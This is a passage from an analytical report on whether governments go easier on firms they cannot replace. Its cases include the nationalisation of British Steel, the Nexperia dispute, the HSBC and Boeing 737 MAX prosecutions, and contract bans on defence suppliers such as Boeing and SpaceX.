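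Britain took ownership of British Steel 15 months later, on 16 July 2026, as ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported. An independent valuation will determine whether Jingye receives anything, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026), and Jingye expects almost nothing. In Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, Jingye says it rescued British Steel from near collapse and made it profitable within a year. Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty, which could lead to international arbitration. It was still demanding compensation in late August, according to Arnoldi (2026), in *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international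 investment*.

Like Northern Rock, a plant losing £700,000 a day may be worth very little without public support. But an arbitration tribunal need not follow the British courts. The treaty may therefore give Jingye a better outside option than a British owner would have, even though it could not stop the government from taking the plant.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government had more trouble keeping production going when it intervened at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself a veto over the company's decisions for up to a year. He feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. In a separate case that October, the Enterprise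 Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging. Without those plants, it could deliver only about 30 percent of its usual output, whoever controlled its head office. Carmakers soon ran short, and some cut production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, after China had begun to let shipments through.

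Wingtech did not get the company back, because the court's measures stayed in force. Nexperia's Dutch head office and its Chinese business are now fighting each other in court. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch equipment maker. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang in the Netherlands.

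On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered more measures to protect Nexperia from its owner, Wingtech (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). It barred Wingtech from interfering in daily business and told it to withdraw some of its claims in China (Nieuws.nl, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*, 2026). Penalties for disobedience can reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed officials are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese business (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

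British officials could keep Scunthorpe running because its furnaces and workers were all in Britain. Dutch officials controlled only part of Nexperia's production, much as British regulators could threaten only a fifth of HSBC's business. Replacing an owner is therefore harder when another government controls people or plants that the critical function needs, even if the owner has no special skill.

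### What would happen if the staff refused

States have seized plants they could not do without, but mostly where the same staff were willing to keep running them. In a typical wartime seizure, the managers wanted production to continue and the workers returned to work. At Scunthorpe, the workers wanted to save their jobs. These cases are therefore much better evidence that a state can override shareholders than that it can force specialists to work.

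Willcox and Landis acknowledged that under their own proposal for peacetime seizures, a plant would have to shut down if a large part of its management refused to follow the government's orders. They expected a sense of responsibility and the fear of public anger to keep people at work. Those pressures are strong during a war, or in a town that depends on its steelworks, but they may have less effect on a few sought-after engineers who could join a competitor the following week.

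## Records of prosecutions and contract bans against firms governments need

A government that needs a firm's specialists may also hesitate to punish the firm for breaking the law. If so, enforcement records should show lighter penalties for firms the government cannot replace than for firms of similar size that committed similar offences. The firms must be similar in size because large firms have better lawyers and more money for fines, whether or not the government needs them. Few studies make this comparison, so most of the evidence comes from cruder counts and individual cases.

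American prosecutors have been cautious about convicting large firms since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The phrase "too big to jail" spread after the 2008 crisis, when prosecutors charged almost no senior bankers.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of five firms that audited most large American companies. Its staff destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of false accounts. Prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002, and a Houston jury convicted it that June. According to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*, the court fined the firm only $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. But Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies, which in effect closed it, and about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned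 the conviction because the trial judge had misdescribed the crime to the jury.

Clients had begun leaving Andersen long before the verdict, and the government suspended the firm from new federal contracts for as long as the indictment lasted, as Government Executive's *Watchdog group calls for better oversight of contractors* (2002) reported. Auditing continued because the four surviving firms took over Andersen's clients and many of its staff.

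Three years later prosecutors had a strong case against one of those four, KPMG, for selling illegal tax shelters. A conviction might have left large companies with only three auditors to choose from. Prosecutors charged several KPMG partners but let the firm pay $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges, suspend them, and drop them if the company pays, reforms and stays out of trouble. The two cases fit the idea that prosecutors are more lenient with firms that are hard to replace. But KPMG had also admitted wrongdoing, while Andersen fought the charge, and the criticism after Andersen's fall would have made prosecutors more careful anyway.

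*Prosecuting in the Shadows* (Baker 2019) describes how agreements of this kind, rare before 2001, became prosecutors' main way of dealing with corporate crime. Prosecutors used one with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Many lawyers justified the change by arguing that a conviction could put a company out of business. Gabriel Markoff tested that claim in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* and found that no publicly traded company had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that, of the 51 convicted companies he found, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange, and 11 had merged or sold themselves on good terms.

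Markoff's result shows that most companies can survive a conviction, but prosecutors had chosen which ones to convict. If they spared the firms most likely to collapse, the survival of the convicted firms is weak evidence of what would have happened to those they spared. Andersen was also a partnership whose business depended on its reputation for honesty, so a conviction threatened it more than it would threaten a manufacturer.

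### How prosecutors decided not to convict HSBC

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that its poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American bank. It had also processed about $660 million in payments that broke US sanctions, sometimes after removing the names of the countries involved. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, less than a tenth of its pre-tax profit for the year, under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Its share price rose on the day of the announcement. Prosecutors charged none of its employees, although the bank had already replaced most of its senior managers.

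The best account of the decision not to prosecute HSBC is the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote from internal Treasury emails. In early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section wanted HSBC to plead guilty. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter, copied to the treasury secretary, that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial trouble through Europe and Asia. On a call the next day, the US bank regulator told colleagues that after a guilty plea it would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. British regulators on the call said that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster.

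On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting at which his department offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement. The offer was "take-it-or-leave-it" and expired in a week, but HSBC went on bargaining for a month and won changes. For instance, the draft required an executive who failed a compliance review to lose the whole year's bonus, but the final text only allowed for senior executives to lose it.

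The emails are good evidence that officials worried about the bank's importance and that the Justice Department's leaders rejected their own specialists' advice. They do not record Holder's reasons, because the department never gave the committee its files. The committee also had not adopted the staff's report. But Holder told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. Two months later he said this remark had been misconstrued and that banks were "not too big to jail".

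Nobody seems to have produced an independent estimate of the damage. Prosecutors asked the Treasury for one, and a Treasury official testified that the department could not offer any meaningful assessment. The most alarming warnings came from Britain, which had an interest in protecting a British bank.

Later cases suggest the danger was manageable. Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty in 2014, after prosecutors consulted the banks' regulators, and both kept their American licences. Five more large banks agreed to plead guilty in 2015, and the Securities and Exchange Commission waived several of the business restrictions that would normally have followed. Other parts of the same government often decide the harshest consequences of a bank's conviction, so officials can convict a bank without closing it if they coordinate beforehand, though a conviction with no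 further consequences is also a milder punishment.

### What the data on bank prosecutions show

Banks have paid large sums. In *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that federal prosecutors obtained more than $9 billion in corporate penalties in 2015, almost $7 billion of it from banks. BNP Paribas alone paid almost $9 billion to prosecutors and regulators combined. Garrett notes that only $140 million of this was officially a criminal fine, and that most of the prosecutors' share was forfeiture of money involved in the crime. The law allowed a fine of up to twice the gain.

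The same large banks also faced prosecutors repeatedly. UBS made agreements with them in 2009, 2011 and 2012, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013. The threat to revive old charges if a bank broke its agreement should have meant harsher treatment for a repeat offender. But when prosecutors decided in 2015 that UBS had broken its 2012 agreement, they fined it only $203 million for the breach, far less than the other banks agreed to pay in that year's currency-manipulation cases.

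By one measure, however, individual bankers were no less likely to be charged than people at other companies. Between 2001 and 2014, prosecutors charged individuals in 23 of 66 agreements with financial institutions, or 35 percent. In an earlier count covering companies of all kinds, Garrett found charges against individuals in 89 of 255 agreements, also 35 percent. Most of the people charged in the bank cases were junior, so top managers of important banks may still have been protected. But the figures suggest that prosecutors were reluctant or unable to charge individuals at companies generally, not just at banks.

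*Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett 2020) compared the last 20 months of the Obama administration with the first 20 of the Trump administration. Total corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion, and the number of financial institutions prosecuted fell from 71 to 17. The earlier period was unusual because it included dozens of settlements with Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade tax. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases must explain most of the fall, since the country's dependence on its banks did not increase fourfold in 2017.

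Cases against large firms also end in settlements for reasons unrelated to whether the state needs the firm. Large firms can afford internal investigations and give prosecutors the results, which earns them credit for cooperating. Responsibility for a crime is often spread over many departments, which makes it harder to prove what any one executive intended. A trial against a rich defendant can occupy a team of prosecutors for years, while a settlement brings in money at once. In a small firm, the owner often committed the crime personally, and the firm has nothing to offer in exchange for leniency. A simple comparison of large and small firms will therefore exaggerate the effect of dependence.

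### Why the Pentagon has so few suppliers

Weapons makers are a better test than banks, because the government is usually their main customer and can punish them by buying elsewhere. But it often has few other suppliers to choose from. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) describes how the number of companies has fallen since the 1990s.

| Type of supplier | At the start | Recently |
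|---|---|---|
| Main aerospace and defence contractors | 51 | 5 |
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |

The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Most of the mergers followed the end of the Cold War, when military spending fell and officials encouraged companies to combine. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) questions whether counting suppliers is the right way to measure competition. The count of five also leaves out newer companies such as SpaceX, which now launches many military satellites.

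Even when several firms compete, the government can be left with only one supplier once it has picked a design. Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition Within the Defense* (2022) notes the risk when upgrades have to come from the original manufacturer. That company has the tools, the trained staff and often the legal rights to the drawings and software. Suppose it fraudulently overcharges the government by $100 million on a fighter, and a rival would need $3 billion and five years to learn to maintain the aircraft. Banning the manufacturer would cost the public 30 times what it lost to the fraud, not counting the cost of aircraft that could not fly in the meantime.

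### How a contract ban works

An official in each agency can suspend or debar a company, and the ban then applies across the federal government. Suspension requires adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to protect the government, and it usually lasts while an investigation or court case continues. Debarment requires stronger evidence, showing that the misconduct more likely than not occurred, and generally lasts up to three years. Either ban can cover the whole company or a single division. Existing contracts normally continue, so a banned company may keep delivering for years.

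The head of an agency can waive a ban in writing for a compelling reason. The Pentagon's rules give four examples of such reasons, including that only the banned contractor can supply the goods, that the need is urgent, and that national defence requires the business to continue. A sole supplier therefore almost automatically meets the conditions for a waiver. Officials also have powers outside this system, such as the supply-chain restrictions they used in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

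A ban is meant to protect the government from firms it cannot trust now, not to punish them, so a company can avoid one by showing that it has reformed. *FCPA Sanctions*, an article by Stevenson and Wagoner, nevertheless argues that officials should use bans to deter foreign bribery. It cites the British arms maker BAE Systems, which paid about $400 million over corrupt practices in 2010 and won more than $6 billion in US contracts the following year. *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) replies that this argument misunderstands the system, because the rules forbid officials to use debarment as a penalty for past misconduct.

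That reply is partly convincing, and it offers an innocent explanation for why large firms escape. A company with 100,000 employees can dismiss the ten who committed a fraud and hire a compliance officer, but a builder with five employees can't remove the wrongdoer if he committed the fraud himself. Still, the waiver rules exist because officials sometimes need a company that they would otherwise refuse to deal with, and in those cases the company's importance does protect it.

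### How often large contractors are barred

Federal agencies reported 423 suspensions and 1,009 debarments in the year to September 2023, according to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates the system. The armed services and other parts of the Defense Department made 211 of the debarments. These are counts of decisions, so a company that an agency suspended and then debarred appears twice. The totals include individuals as well as companies, and the committee does not break them down by company size.

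Robbins and Nguyen (2025), two former debarment officials, looked up the revenue and staff of excluded firms for *Suspension And Debarment* and found that agencies excluded small American firms far more often than large ones. This is partly because most firms are small. They called the number of exclusions in 2025 "shockingly low" at the agencies they usually track, and suggested that agencies now resolve more cases through letters sent before any ban. Their count leaves out the Department of Homeland Security, where exclusions have risen slightly since 2023.

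Conviction records give a fairer comparison, because they start with companies that have broken the law. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, covers 43 of the largest contractors. Since 1990, 16 of them had been convicted of a total of 28 crimes, but the government had suspended only one, General Electric's aircraft division, for five days. The division had diverted millions of dollars of military aid to help finance a sale of jet engines to Israel.

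The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Contracting Fraud* (2019) summarizes a Pentagon report for 2013–17 that counted 409 businesses convicted of fraud but named only nine firms under suspension or debarment. In 2024 Raytheon, one of the few American missile makers, agreed to pay more than $950 million over inflated prices and bribes to a Qatari official. It signed deferred prosecution agreements and kept its government business.

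*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) is older but comes closest to the ideal comparison. It measured how share prices moved when the press reported fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions. Contractors outside the top 100 lost market value and then government revenue, while those in the top 100 lost almost none of either. The difference remained after controls for firm size, type of fraud and previous offenses.

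These controls address much of the objection about size, so this is the strongest statistical evidence that important suppliers get lighter treatment. It does not show why, since a company can rank in the top 100 because nobody else makes its product or because it has good connections in Congress, and the two often go together.

### Lockheed's loan guarantee in 1971

Lockheed, then the largest American defence contractor, nearly ran out of money in 1971. It had lost heavily on the C-5, a military transport plane, and was spending large sums on a civilian airliner, the TriStar. In February the TriStar's engine maker, Rolls-Royce, went into receivership. The British government took over the engine business but would not finish the engine without assurance that Lockheed would survive. Lockheed's 24 banks would not lend it more without a guarantee.

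Congress voted to guarantee up to $250 million of new loans to Lockheed, by 49 to 48 in the Senate and 192 to 189 in the House. Opponents argued that a bankruptcy court could keep the military work going, just as Penn Central's trains had kept running after the railway went bankrupt in 1970. The guarantee was for Lockheed's airliner, which had a close American competitor. The company's military importance therefore helped it get support for a product the armed forces did not need.

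The terms were stricter than many later ones. Lockheed could not pay dividends on its ordinary shares while the loans were outstanding, and the law required the officials in charge to demand new managers if imprudence had caused the crisis. But Lockheed's shareholders kept the company, and its chairman, Daniel Haughton, kept his job until 1976, when he resigned after Senate investigators revealed that Lockheed had bribed foreign officials. By 1977 Lockheed had repaid the loans, and the government had collected about $30 million in fees. As with the bank rescues, the government made a profit but may still have charged too little for the risk.

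### Boeing's rockets in 2003

In 1998 Boeing won 19 of the first 28 launches in an Air Force rocket competition, and Lockheed Martin won the rest. Investigators later found that Boeing employees had thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing launch units from new contracts and moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed Martin. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight said in testimony on debarment and suspension that large contractors had seemed immune until 2003.

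The suspension lasted 20 months, until March 2005, by which time Boeing had agreed to closer supervision of its ethics programme. During the suspension, the Air Force granted waivers for launches it did not want to delay. The ban did not cover Boeing's aircraft, missiles or other military products. Boeing received about $17 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2003, so although the penalty hurt its rocket business, it had little effect on shareholders.

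The Air Force could be strict because Lockheed Martin had a comparable rocket, and the waivers covered cases where switching was impractical. This is what one would expect if governments are harsher on firms they can replace. But the two companies found too few customers for two rockets, and in 2006 they combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The Pentagon supported the merger to keep both rockets available. From then until SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, which first flew in 2018, became available, a similar ban would have left the Pentagon with no American company to launch its heaviest satellites.

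### The quarrel with SpaceX in 2025

By 2025 the government depended on SpaceX for much more than heavy satellites. On 5 June, after the company's founder, Elon Musk, attacked President Trump's tax and spending bill, Trump suggested cancelling the contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. SpaceX had federal contracts worth about $22 billion, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

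Officials then looked into which SpaceX contracts they could cancel. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the federal purchasing agency asked the Defense Department and NASA to list all their contracts with the company, to judge its performance and whether competitors could do the work for less. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that the reviewers found most of the contracts too important to cut.

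The review comes unusually close to showing that officials assess whether a firm can be replaced before deciding whether to punish its owner. The evidence is limited because the accounts are anonymous and the two men soon made peace. The law might also have protected SpaceX. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a government generally may not end a contractor's business in retaliation for political speech, and Musk had criticized a bill, not broken the law.

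Musk's leverage also had limits. If SpaceX had retired Dragon, it would have lost its NASA income and given the government a reason to pay almost any price for a substitute. But Musk was much harder to replace than a bank's shareholders because he both controlled the company and had a leading role in its engineering. In *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*, Billings identifies the danger of relying on a company that one person effectively controls.

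### Government shareholdings and limits on buybacks

Since 2025 the US government has sought more power over its suppliers by investing in them. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets used in weapons. Together with warrants, the shares could give it about 15 percent of the company. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. In August the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already awarded. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile rocket motor business of L3Harris, a large contractor.

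Owning shares in a company does not necessarily give a government control over it. The US government, for instance, agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Ownership can also make a government more reluctant to punish the company. If the government owns 15 percent of a supplier and a contract ban would reduce the supplier's value by $1 billion, the government loses $150 million on its own shares. An investment helps more if it pays for a second factory or a new competitor, since that makes the existing supplier easier to replace.

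An executive order of January 2026 put pressure on the owners more directly. It told the defence secretary to identify contractors that were performing badly on important weapons while buying back shares or paying dividends. Each identified contractor gets 15 days to propose a remedy. The order also called for new contracts to forbid buybacks and dividends during poor performance and to stop linking executives' bonuses to short-term financial results. The order is less than a year old, and a later president could revoke it.

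Like the 1971 ban on Lockheed's dividends, this penalty reaches shareholders and managers without stopping production, which a contract ban cannot do. A sole supplier could refuse to sign a contract with such a clause, but a company like Lockheed Martin, which earns nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government, has few other customers for its fighters and missiles.

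## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Because Boeing also sells airliners, it relies less on the Pentagon than Lockheed Martin does, but the United States needs Boeing for more things. Boeing and the European company Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and Boeing is usually the largest American exporter. It also builds tanker planes, fighters and helicopters for the armed forces. In 2024 about 42 percent of its revenue, or $28 billion, came from US government contracts.

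Airlines could not simply switch to Airbus, which ended 2024 with unfilled orders for about 8,650 aircraft, more than eleven years of work at that year's rate of 766 deliveries. But Boeing's shareholders and chief executive are much easier to replace than its factories and engineers.

### The flight-control software

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is a version of Boeing's best-selling airliner with larger engines. The engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it down. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly triggered the software, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in all.

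The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to its MCAS software, though Indonesian investigators also found mistakes by Lion Air's maintenance staff and crew. In the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admits that its employees deceived the group within the US Federal Aviation Administration that decides how much training pilots need. Unaware that Boeing had extended the software to work at low speeds, the group approved a short computer course instead of simulator sessions. Boeing had a financial motive to avoid simulator sessions, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if regulators required them.

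The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, although it had predicted that the software could cause 15 crashes over 30 years, according to Tyree (2026) in *Supreme Court rejects Boeing's appeal to 737 MAX suit*.

### From a deferred prosecution to no prosecution

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, on the same day, agreed to suspend the charge for three years. They had not consulted the victims' families. A judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, later ruled that this violated the families' rights as crime victims but that he had no power to change the deal.

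On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing workers had opened the panel during assembly and closed it without four bolts, and the company had no record of the work. If the panel had held for another year, prosecutors would probably have dropped the charge by then.

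In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. It criticized Boeing's habit of fixing skipped or faulty steps late in assembly, when workers may have to take out parts and put them back. Boeing had identified this danger in its own risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, but senior executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factories.

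That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He also objected to a requirement to consider diversity when choosing the monitor. He then set a trial for June 2025.

The trial never took place. After Donald Trump became president, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea (Free Malaysia Today, *Crash victims’ families appeal US judge’s decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2025). On 29 May 2025 it signed an agreement not to prosecute and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The table compares the three deals.

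| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal, which never took effect | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| For victims' families | $500 million | Sum left to the judge | Another $444.5 million |
| For airlines | $1,770 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boeing's spending on its own safety and compliance | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
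| Guilty plea | No | Yes | No |
| Supervision | Boeing reported on itself | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

The headline totals, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $1.1 billion in 2025, overstate the punishment. Airlines received 70 percent of the 2021 money, and Boeing had already set that sum aside to compensate them for the grounding. Boeing spends about 40 percent of the 2025 total on itself, and the agreement counts such spending from July 2024, ten months before the two sides signed. The two payments to families come to about $2.7 million for each person who died.

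The law allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or twice what the victims lost. Prosecutors used Boeing's gain, which they put at the $243.6 million it had saved on simulator training. The two fines together reached the maximum on that basis, $487.2 million. The families wanted a fine based on losses, and in June 2024 they asked for $24.8 billion, about 50 times as much, and for the prosecution of Boeing's former leaders, according to ABC News' *Relatives of people killed in 2 Boeing Max crashes ask the US*.

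Victims' families disagreed about the 2025 deal. According to the Department of Justice's *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the families of 29 victims objected to dismissal and another 66 families did not oppose it, though the 66 wanted more money for some of the Lion Air families. One parent of two young children wanted Boeing punished but also wanted the case to end, because every new development brought back the loss.

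O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with many of the objections. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But under the law in his region, a judge can refuse prosecutors' request to dismiss a charge only if they act in bad faith, for instance because they were bribed. Refusing would also have achieved little, because the department had promised not to prosecute Boeing even if the charge remained.

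The families appealed a week later. On 31 March 2026 the appeals court ruled that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the families were too late to challenge it. The court also held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly in 2025, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge served the public. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and its ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

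### What a conviction could have meant

A conviction could have endangered Boeing's status as a federal contractor, according to experts cited by Fortune (2025). But agencies could have granted waivers, as the Air Force did during Boeing's 2003 suspension. A total ban was therefore unlikely, though competitors could have used a conviction against Boeing whenever the Pentagon chose a new aircraft.

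The armed forces kept giving Boeing large contracts throughout the criminal case.

| Date | Contract | Value | Boeing's position in the criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | F-15EX fighters | Up to about $23 billion | Under investigation |
| August 2024 | Two E-7 radar planes | $2.6 billion | Had agreed to plead guilty |
| November 2024 | 15 KC-46 tankers | $2.4 billion | Waiting for the judge to rule on its plea |
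| March 2025 | Development of the F-47 fighter | More than $20 billion | Still charged, after the judge had rejected its plea deal |

Boeing was already building the first three aircraft or had a design ready, so the Air Force could not easily have bought them elsewhere. For the F-47, the Air Force could have chosen Lockheed Martin, but it chose Boeing even though the company had a criminal charge pending against it. The Air Force may simply have preferred Boeing's design, but the choice also kept a second American company developing advanced fighters.

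These contracts have not always been good for Boeing's owners. The company agreed to fixed prices for several military aircraft, including the tanker, and had to pay for overruns itself. Its defence business lost about $5.4 billion in 2024.

### What the owners and managers lost

The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more than the prosecution did. The FAA stopped flights for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020, though only after China, the European Union and many other countries had done so. In January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, at least 37 times the two criminal fines combined. The FAA acted to protect passengers, but the grounding hurt Boeing's owners more than any penalty did. The FAA could keep the MAX grounded that long because airlines can fly old aircraft for another year or two if new ones are late, whereas a bank's customers cannot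 wait that long for their payments.

After the panel blew out in 2024, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. Boeing had made 52 a month before the crashes, so the limit implied about 170 fewer aircraft a year. Quality problems and a seven-week strike often kept production below 38 anyway, which makes it hard to say how much the limit itself cost Boeing. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Its fines were much smaller penalties, such as the $3.1 million it proposed in September 2025 for a series of safety violations.

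Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, about $36 billion in total. The pandemic and military contracts caused much of this, so only part of the total can be counted as a penalty for the crashes. Boeing stopped paying dividends on its ordinary shares in 2020. In October 2024 it raised cash by adding about 129 million ordinary shares to the existing 618 million. An investor who had owned 1 percent of the company and bought none of the new shares then owned about 0.83 percent. The new shares sold for $143 each, about a third of the share price just before the second crash.

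Boeing's shareholders still did better than those of most failed banks because they kept their company. They might have lost more if Boeing had accepted a government rescue in 2020. In March, as airlines stopped flying, Boeing asked for at least $60 billion of public support for the aerospace industry. Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to companies important to national security, and the Treasury could demand shares in return. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said he would look elsewhere if the government insisted on a stake. After the Federal Reserve promised to support the corporate bond market, Boeing raised $25 billion from private investors at the end of April.

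This closely fits the prediction that owners with an outside option can avoid harsh terms, except that the Federal Reserve had helped create that option. As in Farhi and Tirole's model, broad support for credit markets helped a badly run firm without imposing conditions on its owners. Boeing has continued to pay its bondholders in full.

Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. The board replaced him with David Calhoun, a director since 2009 who had helped oversee the company while it developed the MAX. Calhoun announced his departure after the Alaska Airlines accident, and Kelly Ortberg, a former head of an aircraft-parts company, took over in August 2024. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the MAX, and Muilenburg paid $1 million.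 Boeing's shareholders, including some of the investors it had misled, bore the cost of the company's penalty.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. A Delaware court dismissed a suit to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety failures behind the Alaska Airlines accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Investors who accuse Boeing of hiding the MAX's problems lost permission to sue as a group, as Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports. In 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Boeing's appeal in the Southwest pilots' suit for lost wages.

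The victims' families have done better in civil court. Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Most families settled, but Chicago juries awarded $49.5 million to one family in May 2026 and $29 million to another in August (Corry 2026, *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker*). Even the smaller award is more than ten times what the two criminal settlements provided for each victim.

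### Whether dependence protected Boeing from conviction

Prosecutors gave a different reason for settling, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing and so spare it further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Their concern had some basis, because in 2022 a jury had quickly acquitted Mark Forkner, the former Boeing pilot they accused of misleading the FAA, whose conduct was central to the case against the company.

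O'Connor called the claim "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief lawyer had signed a confession in 2021 that covered every element of the crime. Boeing had also accepted that prosecutors alone would decide whether it had broken the agreement. Forkner's defence was that he had become a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing, an argument the company could hardly use. Prosecutors rarely go to trial with better evidence, though a jury can always acquit.

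The department might have preferred to settle even if it was almost certain to win. It calculated that a trial could add only $243.6 million in fines, which Boeing was willing to pay anyway. A conviction might have brought the families more than $444.5 million in court-ordered compensation, but they would have waited longer and might have got less. The department gave up a conviction and an independent monitor in return for quick and certain payment. AirlineGeeks' *DOJ Motions to Dismiss 737 MAX Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the department's acknowledgement that many relatives wanted a trial "regardless of the litigation risks", so money was evidently not their main concern.

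The department had insisted on a conviction in 2024, when the country needed Boeing just as much, so dependence may not explain why it later cared so little about one. It had treated the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson much the same way in 2023, when Ericsson pleaded guilty after breaking a similar agreement. The biggest change between Boeing's two deals was the new administration, which also told prosecutors in May 2025 to impose fewer monitors on companies in general.

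Trump had his own reasons to value Boeing. He announced the F-47 contract himself, and on 14 May 2025 he was present when Qatar Airways signed a very large order with Boeing. Two days later, prosecutors told the victims' families that the government was considering a deal without a guilty plea. The timing fits the idea that Boeing's importance protected it, but nobody has shown that the White House influenced the decision.

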